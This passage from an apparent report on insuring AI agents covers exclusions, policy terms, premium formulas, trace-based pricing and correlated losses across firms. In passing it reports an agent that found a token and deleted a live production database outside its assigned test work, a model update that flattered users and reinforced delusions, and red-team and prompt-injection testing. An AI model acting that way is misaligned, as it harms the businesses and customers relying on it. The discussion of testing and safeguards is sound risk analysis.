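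Salangsang describes endorsements in which some insurers explicitly treat a security failure caused by AI like any other security failure, and cover payments staff make after a deepfake tricks them. These are useful improvements, but they wouldn't settle PocketOS's claim, because the company would still have to show that a security failure had occurred.

Gaps in coverage may widen. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may decide that an expensive decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Some are also discussing exclusions for a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

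*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies AI risk evidence to insurers, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber precaution would have helped in 329 of them. She studied prevention, not whether a policy would have paid, and incidents that reach the news are not a random sample. But an insurer that knows a customer has good passwords and up-to-date software still knows little about whether the customer's AI agent will delete the wrong database.

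### A correction or a gap

Insurers have a good case for ending silent coverage. If they never priced AI losses into premiums, other policyholders are paying to cover companies that use agents carelessly. Vague wording also leads to lawsuits, and a clear exclusion lets another insurer sell a policy for exactly what the first one excludes. Kenneally worries about the lost coverage but still regards an exclusion as a rational decision for an insurer.

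The argument against exclusions is that businesses often can't buy replacement cover. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer that restores the cover contractors lose. If an admitted insurer fails, a state fund usually pays its claims up to a limit. By contrast, when insurers excluded hacking from general liability policies, businesses could buy cyber policies instead. Kenneally also believes that many companies have lost protection without realising it.

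The argument about unpriced risk is also weaker than it looks for professional liability. Suppose a firm's premium reflects $50,000 a year in expected claims from its advisers' mistakes. The firm then gives half the work to an equally error-prone AI agent. About $25,000 of the expected claims now involve AI, and a broad AI exclusion would remove cover for them even though the insurer had already priced them. Unless the premium fell, the firm would pay the same amount to cover half the expected claims.

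Insurers can reasonably reply that an agent's mistakes are more likely to happen all at once, because every conversation uses the same instructions. That is a good reason to cap the insurer's total payment for AI errors, but not to exclude them entirely. Insuraviews expects insurers to move partly in this direction by restoring cover for AI that a company has disclosed and can audit.

### Four kinds of AI cover

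Affirmative insurance explicitly covers AI losses. The simplest kind is an addition to a company's existing policy, like the cyber endorsements. It is cheap to arrange, and a single insurer handles the claim, but it usually keeps the original policy's trigger and may pay only a small part of the main limit. In Salangsang's example, a $5 million cyber programme would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

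A standalone liability policy pays when somebody makes a claim over what the AI did. Armilla sells such policies through the Lloyd's market in London, and Testudo is another specialist in AI liability. These policies can fit agents much better, since they can name invented answers or unauthorised actions as triggers. But a policy that covers only liability to others would leave PocketOS to pay for its own recovery work.

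Fortune's examples of what AIUC's insurance could cover are a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. In early 2026 ElevenLabs announced the first policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers the actions of ElevenLabs' agents when its customers deploy them, and certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

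The announcement doesn't name the "leading insurers" it mentions or give the policy's limit, trigger, deductible or exclusions. It also doesn't make clear whether a customer could claim directly on the policy or would have to sue ElevenLabs first. The limit matters especially because customers run more than three million of these agents. A $10 million limit shared among all of them would be about $3 per agent. ElevenLabs and AIUC both use the policy to attract customers, so a business should ask for the policy wording before relying on the coverage.

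A performance guarantee instead pays when a measured result falls below an agreed level. Munich Re's aiSure is the best-known example. Suppose a vendor promises a shop that its agent will handle 98% of refunds correctly, and reviewers check 2,000 random refunds each quarter. If the guarantee paid whenever the sample fell below 98%, a vendor whose agent was exactly 98% accurate would pay in almost half of all quarters by chance alone. With a threshold of 97.5%, this would happen in about one in 20 quarters.

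The shop wouldn't need to prove negligence or a security breach, so such a guarantee suits frequent, small errors. It works poorly for rare disasters, because an agent that completes 9,999 tasks correctly and deletes the database on the next one still has a success rate of 99.99%.

The fourth kind combines monitoring with cover. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions in advance and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is attractive because Harbor would lose money when its guardrail fails. Such a check might have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the agent's command had to pass through it. But $10 million, some of which has to pay for staff and software, wouldn't cover many large losses. Harbor would probably need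 backing from an insurer or reinsurer to offer substantial limits.

PYMNTS reports that companies including Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker offer standalone AI policies with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The limits offered don't show how many companies have bought a policy or how large a limit they got. ElevenLabs has a policy in force, but its limit is unknown. An insurer that advertises $50 million may not offer that much for an agent with access to a payments system.

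### When many errors count as one

The amount an insurer pays also depends on a few terms in the policy. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. The limit is the most the insurer will pay for one loss or for the whole year, and a sublimit is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. An aggregation clause determines whether several similar errors count as one loss or many.

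Suppose a travel company has a policy with a $10,000 deductible per loss, a $250,000 limit per loss and a $1 million annual limit. After a faulty update, its agent promises 300 customers a discount that doesn't exist, and the company owes each of them $1,200. In another year, the agent gives four corporate clients the same wrong visa advice, which costs each of them $300,000.

| | 300 customers, $1,200 each | Four clients, $300,000 each |
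|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $360,000 | $1.2 million |
| Insurer pays if each error is a separate loss | $0 | $1 million |
| Insurer pays if all the errors are one loss | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The company wants small errors to count as one loss, because none of them exceeds the deductible alone, and large errors to count separately, so that each gets its own limit. The insurer wants the reverse. If the policy also has a $100,000 annual sublimit for AI errors, the insurer pays at most $100,000 a year for them, however they are counted.

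Liability policies commonly combine claims that come from the same or "related" acts. This rule is easy to apply when one faulty instruction produces 300 identical promises, but much harder when an agent invents 300 different answers to 300 different questions over six months. The same model produced all of them, but no single fault may connect them. A policy for agents could avoid much of the dispute over which claims are related by defining one loss as all errors that result from the same fault in the same version of the agent.

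At PocketOS, a single command caused all the damage, so the hundred rental companies' claims would almost certainly count as one loss. Under the travel company's terms, an insurer that accepted the claims would pay $190,000 of the $200,000. If the policy applied its deductible to each customer separately, the insurer would pay nothing.

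## Pricing the risk of an agent

An insurer has to set a premium before it knows which losses will occur. For car insurance, it can start from millions of past claims and expect next year to resemble last year. Insurers have seen few claims over agents so far, and many of those involve models that providers have since replaced.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

Liability claims can take a year or more to arrive and settle, so an insurer pricing a 2027 policy would mostly have claims from 2025 or earlier. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months, which would be a 64-fold increase in two years. An agent that once drafted refund emails may now run the whole refund process, and claims from its earlier work are little help in pricing the new risk.

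The frequency and cost of failures can also move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues include an AIUC analysis that found publicly recorded AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, and an insurer using the 2023 rate would have overestimated the 2025 rate fivefold. AIUC cautions that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Over the same period, the largest claims grew from small sums like Jake Moffatt's to lawsuits over millions of dollars.

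An agent's record can become misleading even if nobody changes the agent. A Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) presentation on insuring AI models distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the right answer to the same input changes. A shop would see covariate shift if a new product brought in unfamiliar questions, and concept drift if it cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 and the agent kept applying the old rule.

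Li argues in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article in the society's magazine, that the risk of an agent is hard to price because agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way. The thin trail is the more serious problem, because an insurer can learn little about future losses from one that nobody can explain. Insurers already handle unpredictable behavior when they price cover for human drivers.

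### What underwriters ask

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should accept a customer and at what price. Many technology companies buy standard professional liability cover with an AI endorsement. Underwriters price it from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as insurance consultant Joerg Proeve describes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Testudo, an AI liability specialist, told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from the model provider, the application and the customer's business. Quick quotes keep small policies affordable, but two shops using the same model could get similar prices even if one lets its agent refund up to $50 and the other up to $50,000.

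Trout and colleagues suggest more specific questions. Does the agent serve customers or staff? Does it recommend actions or carry them out? How open-ended is its job? Can the company restore an earlier version, and how often do staff override the agent? They also suggest asking who is responsible for AI risk and whether that person can explain the main safeguards.

One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The shop's refund agent has all three, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends money. Many useful customer-service agents would break the rule too, so an underwriter should treat a violation as a reason to ask about compensating controls, such as a coded limit on refunds.

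A questionnaire helps an insurer price risk only if the answers are accurate. According to Proeve, about half of the cyber insurance applicants who said they used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began checking after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. Agents are harder to check from outside, because a scan of a company's website can't show what its agent has permission to do.

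The answers can also be true but uninformative. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the broker Lockton warns that human safeguards lose effectiveness as agents act faster, which could change how insurers price autonomous transactions. An underwriter who hears that a manager approves every large refund should also ask how many the manager approves in an hour.

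Cowbell, a cyber insurer, wants to replace one-off answers with continuous data from customers' AI systems. It rates how well a company can see what its AI is doing, how reliably the AI uses its authority, and how well the company governs it. Cowbell compares judging an agent by its model's benchmark scores to predicting a driver's accidents from an engine blueprint. The criticism is fair, but Cowbell sells the alternative, and its announcement includes no evidence that its ratings predict claims.

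Most insurers are less advanced. An interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* said underwriters were considering AI policies, access controls and staff training, but he couldn't confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion.

### Tests in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose using performance evaluations to estimate how often an agent fails and red teaming to estimate how much a failure could cost. For the shop, an evaluation would run the agent on a realistic mix of requests and count the wrong refunds. A red team would try to get the largest possible refund. If a coded check caps each payment at $200, the testers should find that no single wrong payment can exceed that amount, though they might also find a way to repeat it. Insurers can add data on the cost of similar human errors to the red team's findings, since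 bad financial advice does the same damage whether it comes from an agent or a person.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that current evaluations are not fit for underwriting, because most score a model's capability on fixed tasks and don't show how it fails in real use (Global Reinsurance). Its report focuses on models such as Mythos, which Anthropic initially released only to selected partners. The report's author, Ed Pocock, says, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" (Insurance Business, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). This claim is too strong for most agents. A bank that uses a restricted model in its customer-service agent can still let an insurer test the agent, which is what the insurer would cover.

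Proeve's objection is harder to answer. An insurer needs to know that a worse test score leads to more claims, and how many more, and he has seen no public demonstration of this. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems. Even if all of them were insured and 5% had a claim each year, Armilla would have only about 25 claims a year from which to learn which scores predict claims.

Performance guarantees mostly avoid this difficulty, because the measured result itself triggers the payment. Munich Re uses a model's past performance data to estimate how likely it is to underperform.

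### A schematic premium

Trout and colleagues combine these estimates in a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of failure per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the industry it works in. The accumulation factor adds a charge for the risk that many policyholders will suffer losses at once from the same cause.

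If a shop's agent handles 1.2 million conversations a year and fails once in every 50,000, at an average cost of $2,000 per failure, the shop would have 24 failures a year, costing $48,000 in total. Multiplying by factors of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky sector and 1.2 for accumulation raises the figure to $69,120. Dividing by 0.9 for a 10% margin gives a premium of $76,800.

| Failure rate | Failures a year | Expected loss | Premium |
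|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 2.4 | $4,800 | $7,680 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 24 | $48,000 | $76,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | $240,000 | $384,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 | $2.4 million | $3.84 million |

The premium is proportional to the failure rate, the input the insurer knows least about. If 5,000 simulated conversations produced no failures, the 3/n rule would still allow a failure rate that puts the premium as high as about $2.3 million. Improving the safeguard factor from 0.8 to 0.6 would save the shop only $19,200.

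The average cost of a failure can also be misleading, because the insurer's payout depends on how the losses are distributed. With a $10,000 deductible per loss, the insurer pays nothing if each of the 24 failures costs $2,000. If instead 99% of failures cost $20 and 1% cost about $198,000, the average is still $2,000, but the insurer's expected payout is about $45,000 a year.

Trout and colleagues' formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. If a 20% commission and 10% for running costs also had to come out of the premium, the divisor would be 0.6 and the shop would pay $115,200.

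### Charging by use

In the example, the shop pays 6.4 cents per conversation. If it expected 1.2 million conversations but had two million, an insurer that charged by use could bill it another $51,200 at the end of the year. A premium based on the shop's revenue would not reflect the extra use. Data from AIUC's partners suggest that usage often jumps when a company moves an agent from a pilot into production, so an estimate based on last year's usage may also be far too low.

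Trout and colleagues compare usage-based premiums to commercial car insurance that relies on tracking devices. The model provider already counts calls to its model and the amount of text processed, and could share those counts with the insurer. It could also report which model version the company uses, whether safety filters are on, and how often the agent calls tools that move money or change records. Pricing by usage would make insurance cheaper for light users, who otherwise subsidise heavy ones.

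Text volume is a poor measure of risk, however. It rises when an agent reasons longer before each answer, which may make the agent safer. For the shop, the number and value of refunds would be a better basis, and the shop's own payment system records both.

### Discounts for safeguards

Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount would save the shop $19,200 a year, which would more than pay for a guardrail that costs $10,000 to run.

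The discount should depend on how well the safeguard works and how much of the loss it affects. CaMeL, for example, separates the user's instructions from the data an agent reads, so that text planted in the data can't take control of the agent. Trout and colleagues say insurers should reward this design more than software that only tries to recognise such attacks. But if these attacks account for only 10% of the shop's expected losses, even a perfect defence justifies a discount of at most 10%.

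An insurer can also count a safeguard twice. If the performance evaluation ran with the shop's guardrails switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects them. Applying a system factor of 0.8 for the same guardrails would then make the premium 20% too low.

Trout and colleagues want a standard score for agents, modelled on the Insurance Services Office's rating of towns' fire protection from 0 to 105.5. Property insurers use the fire score to set premiums and can check it against long records of fires. The designers of an agent score would have to guess how much weight to give each safeguard until enough claims arrived. AIUC would probably welcome such a score, because its certification already produces much of the necessary information.

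### Pricing from traces

Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method that uses an agent's traces. They price an episode (one task that an agent performs for one customer) together with its trace, the assets at risk and the policy terms. A single price for the product would be wrong for almost everyone, because the same action costs some customers far more than others.

Xu and colleagues' software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending money or deleting. It then scores the action on five measures. For coding tasks, the formula is:

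action risk = irreversibility × (0.35 × reach + 0.25 × uncertainty + 0.15 × timing + 0.25 × attribution)

Irreversibility runs from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion, so an action that changes nothing has no risk, no matter how uncertain the agent was. Reach reflects how many files, records or people the action affects. Attribution reflects how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss.

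In one worked example, an agent repairs date-handling code and then runs a migration, which rewrites records in a live database. The migration scores 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90), or 0.62. Editing the code scores 0.08, and the other eight actions, all reads and checks, score zero.

The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action risk plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions. This prevents a long series of harmless reads from hiding one dangerous step. A standard S-shaped curve turns R into a probability of failure:

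p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The expected claim then depends on the policy:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the limit and ρ the share of the remaining loss that the customer keeps. The factor v lowers the figure when it would be hard to show that the agent was responsible, and E is the average over possible losses. If an episode has a 10% chance of a $30,000 loss, the expected loss is $3,000. With a $2,000 deductible, a $20,000 limit, a 20% customer share and v = 0.9, the expected claim is $1,440.

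The premium adds a charge for the worst outcomes. CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and the worked example uses:

Premium = 1.05 × L + 0.3 × CVaR95 + $50

The tail charge matters because two agents with the same expected loss can need very different reserves. An agent that causes about a hundred $100 losses a year has an expected loss of $10,000 and a CVaR95 of about $12,000, so its premium would be about $14,000. An agent with a 1% chance of a single $1 million loss has the same expected loss but a CVaR95 of $200,000, so its premium would be about $70,500. An insurer with many such policies could charge less if the losses are independent.

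Charging enough to cover the worst outcomes drives customers away. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums with the 0.3 charge covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of trials. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

For the database migration, Xu and colleagues calculate a 22% chance of a $29,200 loss, an expected loss of $6,453, a CVaR95 of about $18,327 and a premium of $12,324. They leave out the deductible, the limit and v, and make two errors that almost cancel out. First, they count only one action as the riskiest fifth of ten, when it should be two. Counting both lowers the probability of the loss to 13%. Second, their CVaR95 is too low, because with a 13% chance of a $29,200 loss, the worst 5% of outcomes all cost $29,200. Correcting both errors gives a premium of about $12,800.

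Either way, the company would pay more than $12,000 to insure one task against a $29,200 loss. It would do much better to test the migration on a copy of the database first.

### When review is worth its cost

Xu and colleagues would therefore use the same scores to decide when to stop an agent and ask a person. A review is worthwhile when it is expected to prevent more loss than it costs. They assume an engineer's review costs $80. If reviews prevent half of losses, the engineer should check any action with an expected loss above $160, which includes the migration.

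Staff review could be worth its cost to the shop for large refunds, but not for every conversation. If 1.3% of conversations contain a failure that costs $30, reading one saves at most about 39 cents on average, while the two minutes of staff time it takes cost $1. But if 5% of large refunds are wrong and the average one is $250, checking each could save $12.50.

An insurer that applied the rule would count only the losses it pays for. If the policy had a $10,000 deductible per loss, the insurer would find no ordinary refund worth reviewing, even if the shop lost money on hundreds of them. The shop therefore needs to run the calculation with its own losses.

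### How good the evidence is

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on five simulated sets of 5,000 episodes. A single price for every customer was wrong by $17,700 on average, while prices based on traces were wrong by $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged financial customers by up to $55,000.

Most of that unfairness has little to do with traces. The paper's average claim costs by type of task account for it almost exactly:

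| Task | Average expected claim | Error of a single $19,900 price |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | $75,200 | $55,300 too low |
| Coding | $2,900 | $17,000 too high |
| Web and customer support | $1,300 | $18,600 too high |
| Documents | $300 | $19,600 too high |

An insurer could correct these errors before seeing any trace, by asking what the agent does. The traces add information about differences between episodes of the same type, but the simulation makes that information unrealistically good. For each episode, the software drew a hidden probability of failure and generated the trace from it, with a little random noise. It then multiplied the same probability by the average loss to get the "correct" price. The test shows that the method can recover a number that the simulation put into the trace.

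The simulated losses are also implausibly high. Each financial task has a 15% chance of causing a loss, and the average loss is $501,000. No company would keep running such an agent. The failure probabilities come from published benchmarks, where failing usually means not completing the task, and most uncompleted tasks don't lead to an insurance claim.

The researchers also used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. The method still beat a single price on customer types that it hadn't seen during calibration. For 41 episodes labelled as financial, for example, the average error fell from $6,080 to $1,890. The losses, however, were hypothetical. Documented rules assigned each trace a customer and an expected loss, and the trace-based price used that expected loss as an input. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using the same rules to produce both the losses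 and an input to the price.

In an audit, an expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the expert was checking suggested labels, and people often accept a reasonable suggestion that they wouldn't have made themselves. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

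They report that reviewing the 18.8% of episodes their method selected reduced CVaR95 by 72%, to $3,069, on the 1,000 coding traces. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of episodes and reduced CVaR95 only to $5,018. This is useful evidence that a review policy should consider what is at stake as well as which tool the agent uses. But nobody reviewed these tasks while the agents were running, so the 72% depends on an assumption about how much loss a review prevents. It also depends on the rules used to assign the losses.

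The score predicts failure only weakly. On 5,000 coding traces its AUC was 0.637, which means it rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools reached 0.676, so Xu and colleagues gave up some accuracy for a score that an insurer can explain to a customer.

Even the AUC of 0.637 may overstate how well the score ranks traces. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.548 for R alone and says that the higher figure needed only a two-number calibration. Fitting an S-shaped curve either keeps the traces in the same order or reverses the whole order, so it can't raise the AUC from 0.548 to 0.637. Either the better version used extra information or one of the figures is wrong.

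The score may even rank risks in the wrong order for customer service. In a small test on τ-bench, Xu and colleagues found that agents could fail because a policy stopped them from acting, which left a trace with few risky actions. A score built for coding would rate those failures as safe. An insurer would need to recalibrate it for the shop, using claims data that doesn't exist yet.

### Which agents can be priced

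Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price only agents with a bounded role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable traces. They support this with a theorem about the number of past episodes needed before trace-based prices reliably beat a single price. The number grows in proportion to:

B⁴ × d / Δ²

B is the largest possible loss, d is the number of features needed to describe a trace, and Δ measures how much customers and traces differ in expected cost. The data required doubles when d doubles, and increases 16-fold when B doubles and Δ stays the same. A refund agent with three tools needs far fewer features than an assistant that can use any website.

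The theorem gives an amount of data that would be enough under its assumptions, including that episodes are independent. It doesn't prove that less data would fail or that general-purpose agents are impossible to price. Insurers already cover whole companies whose employees do all sorts of work, using crude ratings and limits on what they will pay.

The better argument for bounded roles is practical. Customers need to know which activities a policy covers, and insurers need similar cases to compare. The agent's permissions must also enforce the limits of its role. PocketOS assigned its agent a job in a test environment, but the agent found a token that could delete the live database, so a premium based on the job description would have been far too low.

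### Hidden information

Two companies may run financial advice agents that look identical to an insurer, even though only one has good filters and human oversight. If the insurer charges both the same, the careful company may decide that the policy is too expensive and leave. Economists call this adverse selection. For example, if half of an insurer's customers expect losses of $20,000 a year and half expect $100,000, a shared price has to be at least $60,000 to cover the losses. If the careful customers leave, the price has to rise to at least $100,000.

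The same thing happens in Xu and colleagues' simulated market, where low-risk customers leave and financial companies make up a growing share of those that remain. In practice the problem may be milder at first, because adverse selection requires customers to know their own risk. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, so many companies may know no more about their failure rates than the insurer does.

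Sharing traces and test results would help, but customers and insurers both have reasons to avoid it. Proeve writes that customers fear an insurer will use the data against them when they claim. An insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may be sued. He proposes an independent body between them, similar to a credit-rating agency. That would reduce the insurer's conflict of interest, but only if customers didn't choose and pay the rating body.

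### Taking less care once insured

Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the shop with $48,000 in expected losses could halve them with a guardrail that costs $10,000 a year. Without insurance, the shop would buy the guardrail because it would save $24,000 in expected losses. If insurance covered all its losses at a fixed premium, the shop would have no financial reason to buy it, because the insurer would get the savings.

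Making the shop pay 20% of each loss, a common remedy, isn't enough here, because the guardrail would then save the shop only $4,800 a year. The shop's share would have to be about 42% for the guardrail to pay for itself. A discount works much better, since halving the $76,800 premium to reflect the lower failure rate would save the shop $38,400.

The discount works only if the shop keeps the guardrail running, so the insurer has to check during the year. Xu and colleagues recommend that customers disclose an agent's tasks, independence and transaction limits, and that insurers reconsider the price after a major model upgrade. They would let insurers reduce or cancel cover if a customer moved an agent into riskier work without telling them.

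Cancelling the whole policy would be harsh if the shop had only raised its refund limit from $50 to $500. The insurer could instead keep paying up to $50 for each wrong refund, which is the risk it priced, and leave the shop to cover the rest until it disclosed the new limit and paid the premium for it.

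## Very large losses and losses that hit many firms at once

An insurer can charge the right premium for every agent it covers and still be ruined if one fault makes thousands of those agents fail in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that a single cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once.

### When losses stop averaging out

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each policyholder has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The expected loss is $1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, about 100 policyholders claim each year, and the average loss per policy is nearly always between $800 and $1,200. The standard deviation of that average, which measures how much it typically differs from $1,000, is about $100. With a million policies, it would be about $10.

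Xu and colleagues give a formula for what happens when the policies also share a cause of loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a common failure, such as a faulty model update, that raises the average loss per policy from $1,000 to $200,000. The expected loss is then 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,990. As the insurer sells more policies, the standard deviation of the average loss no longer falls towards zero. It approaches

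√(q × (1 − q)) × (S − I)

where q is the chance of the common failure, S is the average loss in a year when it happens and I is the average loss in an ordinary year. Here that is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $199,000, or about $19,800, whether the insurer sells ten thousand policies or ten million.

If the insurer charged exactly $2,990 for each of its 10,000 policies, it would collect $29.9 million a year and pay out about $10 million in an ordinary year. A failure that hit many firms at once would cost it $2 billion, or 67 years of premiums. There is a 90% chance of no such failure in the first ten years, so the insurer would probably look very profitable for a decade.

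To survive the bad year, it would need almost $2 billion in reserve, or about $197,000 per policy. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for tying up that money, the reserve alone would add nearly $10,000 to each premium, over three times the expected loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk (2026)*, a study of 26 insurance products, concludes that customers wouldn't pay a premium large enough to cover such a loss. None of the products publicly offers cover for a single provider's failure that affects many policyholders.

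Property insurers limit accumulation risk by spreading their policies across places. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, points out that a hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Ohio, but a cyberattack can reach companies of any size in either state. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance seller Armilla make the same argument about AI in a report covered by Asia Insurance Review. A hospital and a bank can fail at the same time if they run the same model.

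### What agents have in common

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues wrote that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for over 80% of deployments. The figure is rough, since elsewhere they call it a share of the market and say that nobody systematically tracks the share of deployed agents that rely on these three.

Spreading policies across three providers helps only partly. If each provider served a third of the 10,000 policyholders and had its own independent 1% chance of a common failure, failures would be a third as large but three times as frequent. The standard deviation would fall from $19,800 to about $11,400. It would fall by less if the providers' models shared weaknesses. Researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen warn that apparently separate systems may fail alike because they rely on similar data, designs or decision logic (Cueto,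 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Their evidence is informed opinion from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't measure how often models fail together.

Trout and colleagues report that most developers can switch to another provider's model if their usual one fails. This works well for outages, but it is less useful when a model keeps running and starts making subtle mistakes, because developers won't switch until someone notices the mistakes.

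Agents also share cloud computers, tools and software libraries. Three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, could affect agents from every provider.

Finally, agents can react to one another. Trading programs have already caused sudden market crashes in which each program's sales prompted others to sell. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI (2026)* adds that agents trained on overlapping data may adopt the same strategy without contact with one another. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study failures among many agents full-time.

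The table separates what has happened from what insurers fear.

| Shared cause | Observed | Still a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because it flattered users and reinforced delusions | An update makes thousands of companies' agents take costly wrong actions |
| Common tool | Researchers found a flaw that could expose customer data through all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform | Criminals exploit such a flaw everywhere before the vendor fixes it |
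| Software outside AI | In 2024 a faulty cybersecurity update disabled about 8.5 million devices | A similar fault stops or corrupts agents across the economy |
| Agents' reactions | In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat read users' posts about its "evil" persona, which made the persona easier to bring out | Agents at competing banks set off a spiral of selling |

Trout and colleagues report no major loss so far from a weakness common to all agents or from agents' reactions to one another. The 2024 outage is the best evidence that a shared dependency can be expensive. Trout and colleagues estimate that it cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, but AI did not cause it. An insurer therefore has good reason to believe that a shared AI failure is possible, but almost no data from which to estimate the 1% in the example.

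### Are single losses growing?

Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst individual losses are getting larger. They cite the Air Canada chatbot, which cost the airline C$812.02, and then Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google.

The Minnesota solar company sued Google in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, it alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the company. The complaint says that none of the web pages cited in Google's AI summary supported the claim.

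Wolf River first estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The contracts described individually in the complaint, including one for $150,000, add up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so Wolf River still has to prove most of the loss. Trout and colleagues nevertheless state as fact that the false claims cost it tens of millions in contracts.

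No court had ruled on those allegations when a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. The judge found only that Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving the case to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The article describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than some earlier AI libel suits, because the company appears to have evidence of lost business and not to be a public figure.

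Google faces similar claims elsewhere. In July 2026 it failed to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case can now continue, but Starbuck still has to prove his claims. A German court has held Google liable for false statements in its AI summaries. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

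Families have filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies, alleging that AI contributed to the deaths. Trout and colleagues expect that these suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and the people who died were young.

This is weak evidence of a trend in losses from agents, because it compares a small sum that a tribunal awarded with much larger sums that plaintiffs want. Google's summaries also only make statements and don't take actions such as issuing refunds or deleting databases. In addition, the largest loss tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if the typical loss stays the same. It is still reasonable to expect larger losses from agents, because companies are giving them control over more money and more important systems.

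A court ruling can also cause losses at many firms at once. If an appeal court decided that companies are liable for whatever their AI tells the public, every insurer covering such companies would face higher claims at the same time. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in the law helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

A policy limit caps what an insurer owes for one enormous loss, but if the same fault caused large losses at 1,000 companies with $10 million policies, their insurers could owe $10 billion.

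### Excluding the provider's failures

The simplest remedy is for insurers to refuse to cover the shared failure. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from model providers' failures for now, and say that insurers already use such exclusions. In the example, this would bring the expected claim back down to about $1,000 and remove the need for the $2 billion reserve. AIUC, Trout's employer, has an interest in this advice because insurers will back its policies more readily if those policies exclude the largest losses.

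The objection to this exclusion is that it removes the cover customers most need. A shop would have to bear a loss that it could do little to prevent and, under most providers' contracts, could not recover. Trout and colleagues concede that AI exclusions in general leave businesses on their own "when they most need support". They also think cover for business interrupted by a supplier's AI failure is probably the most important kind after cover for a company's own losses and its liability to others.

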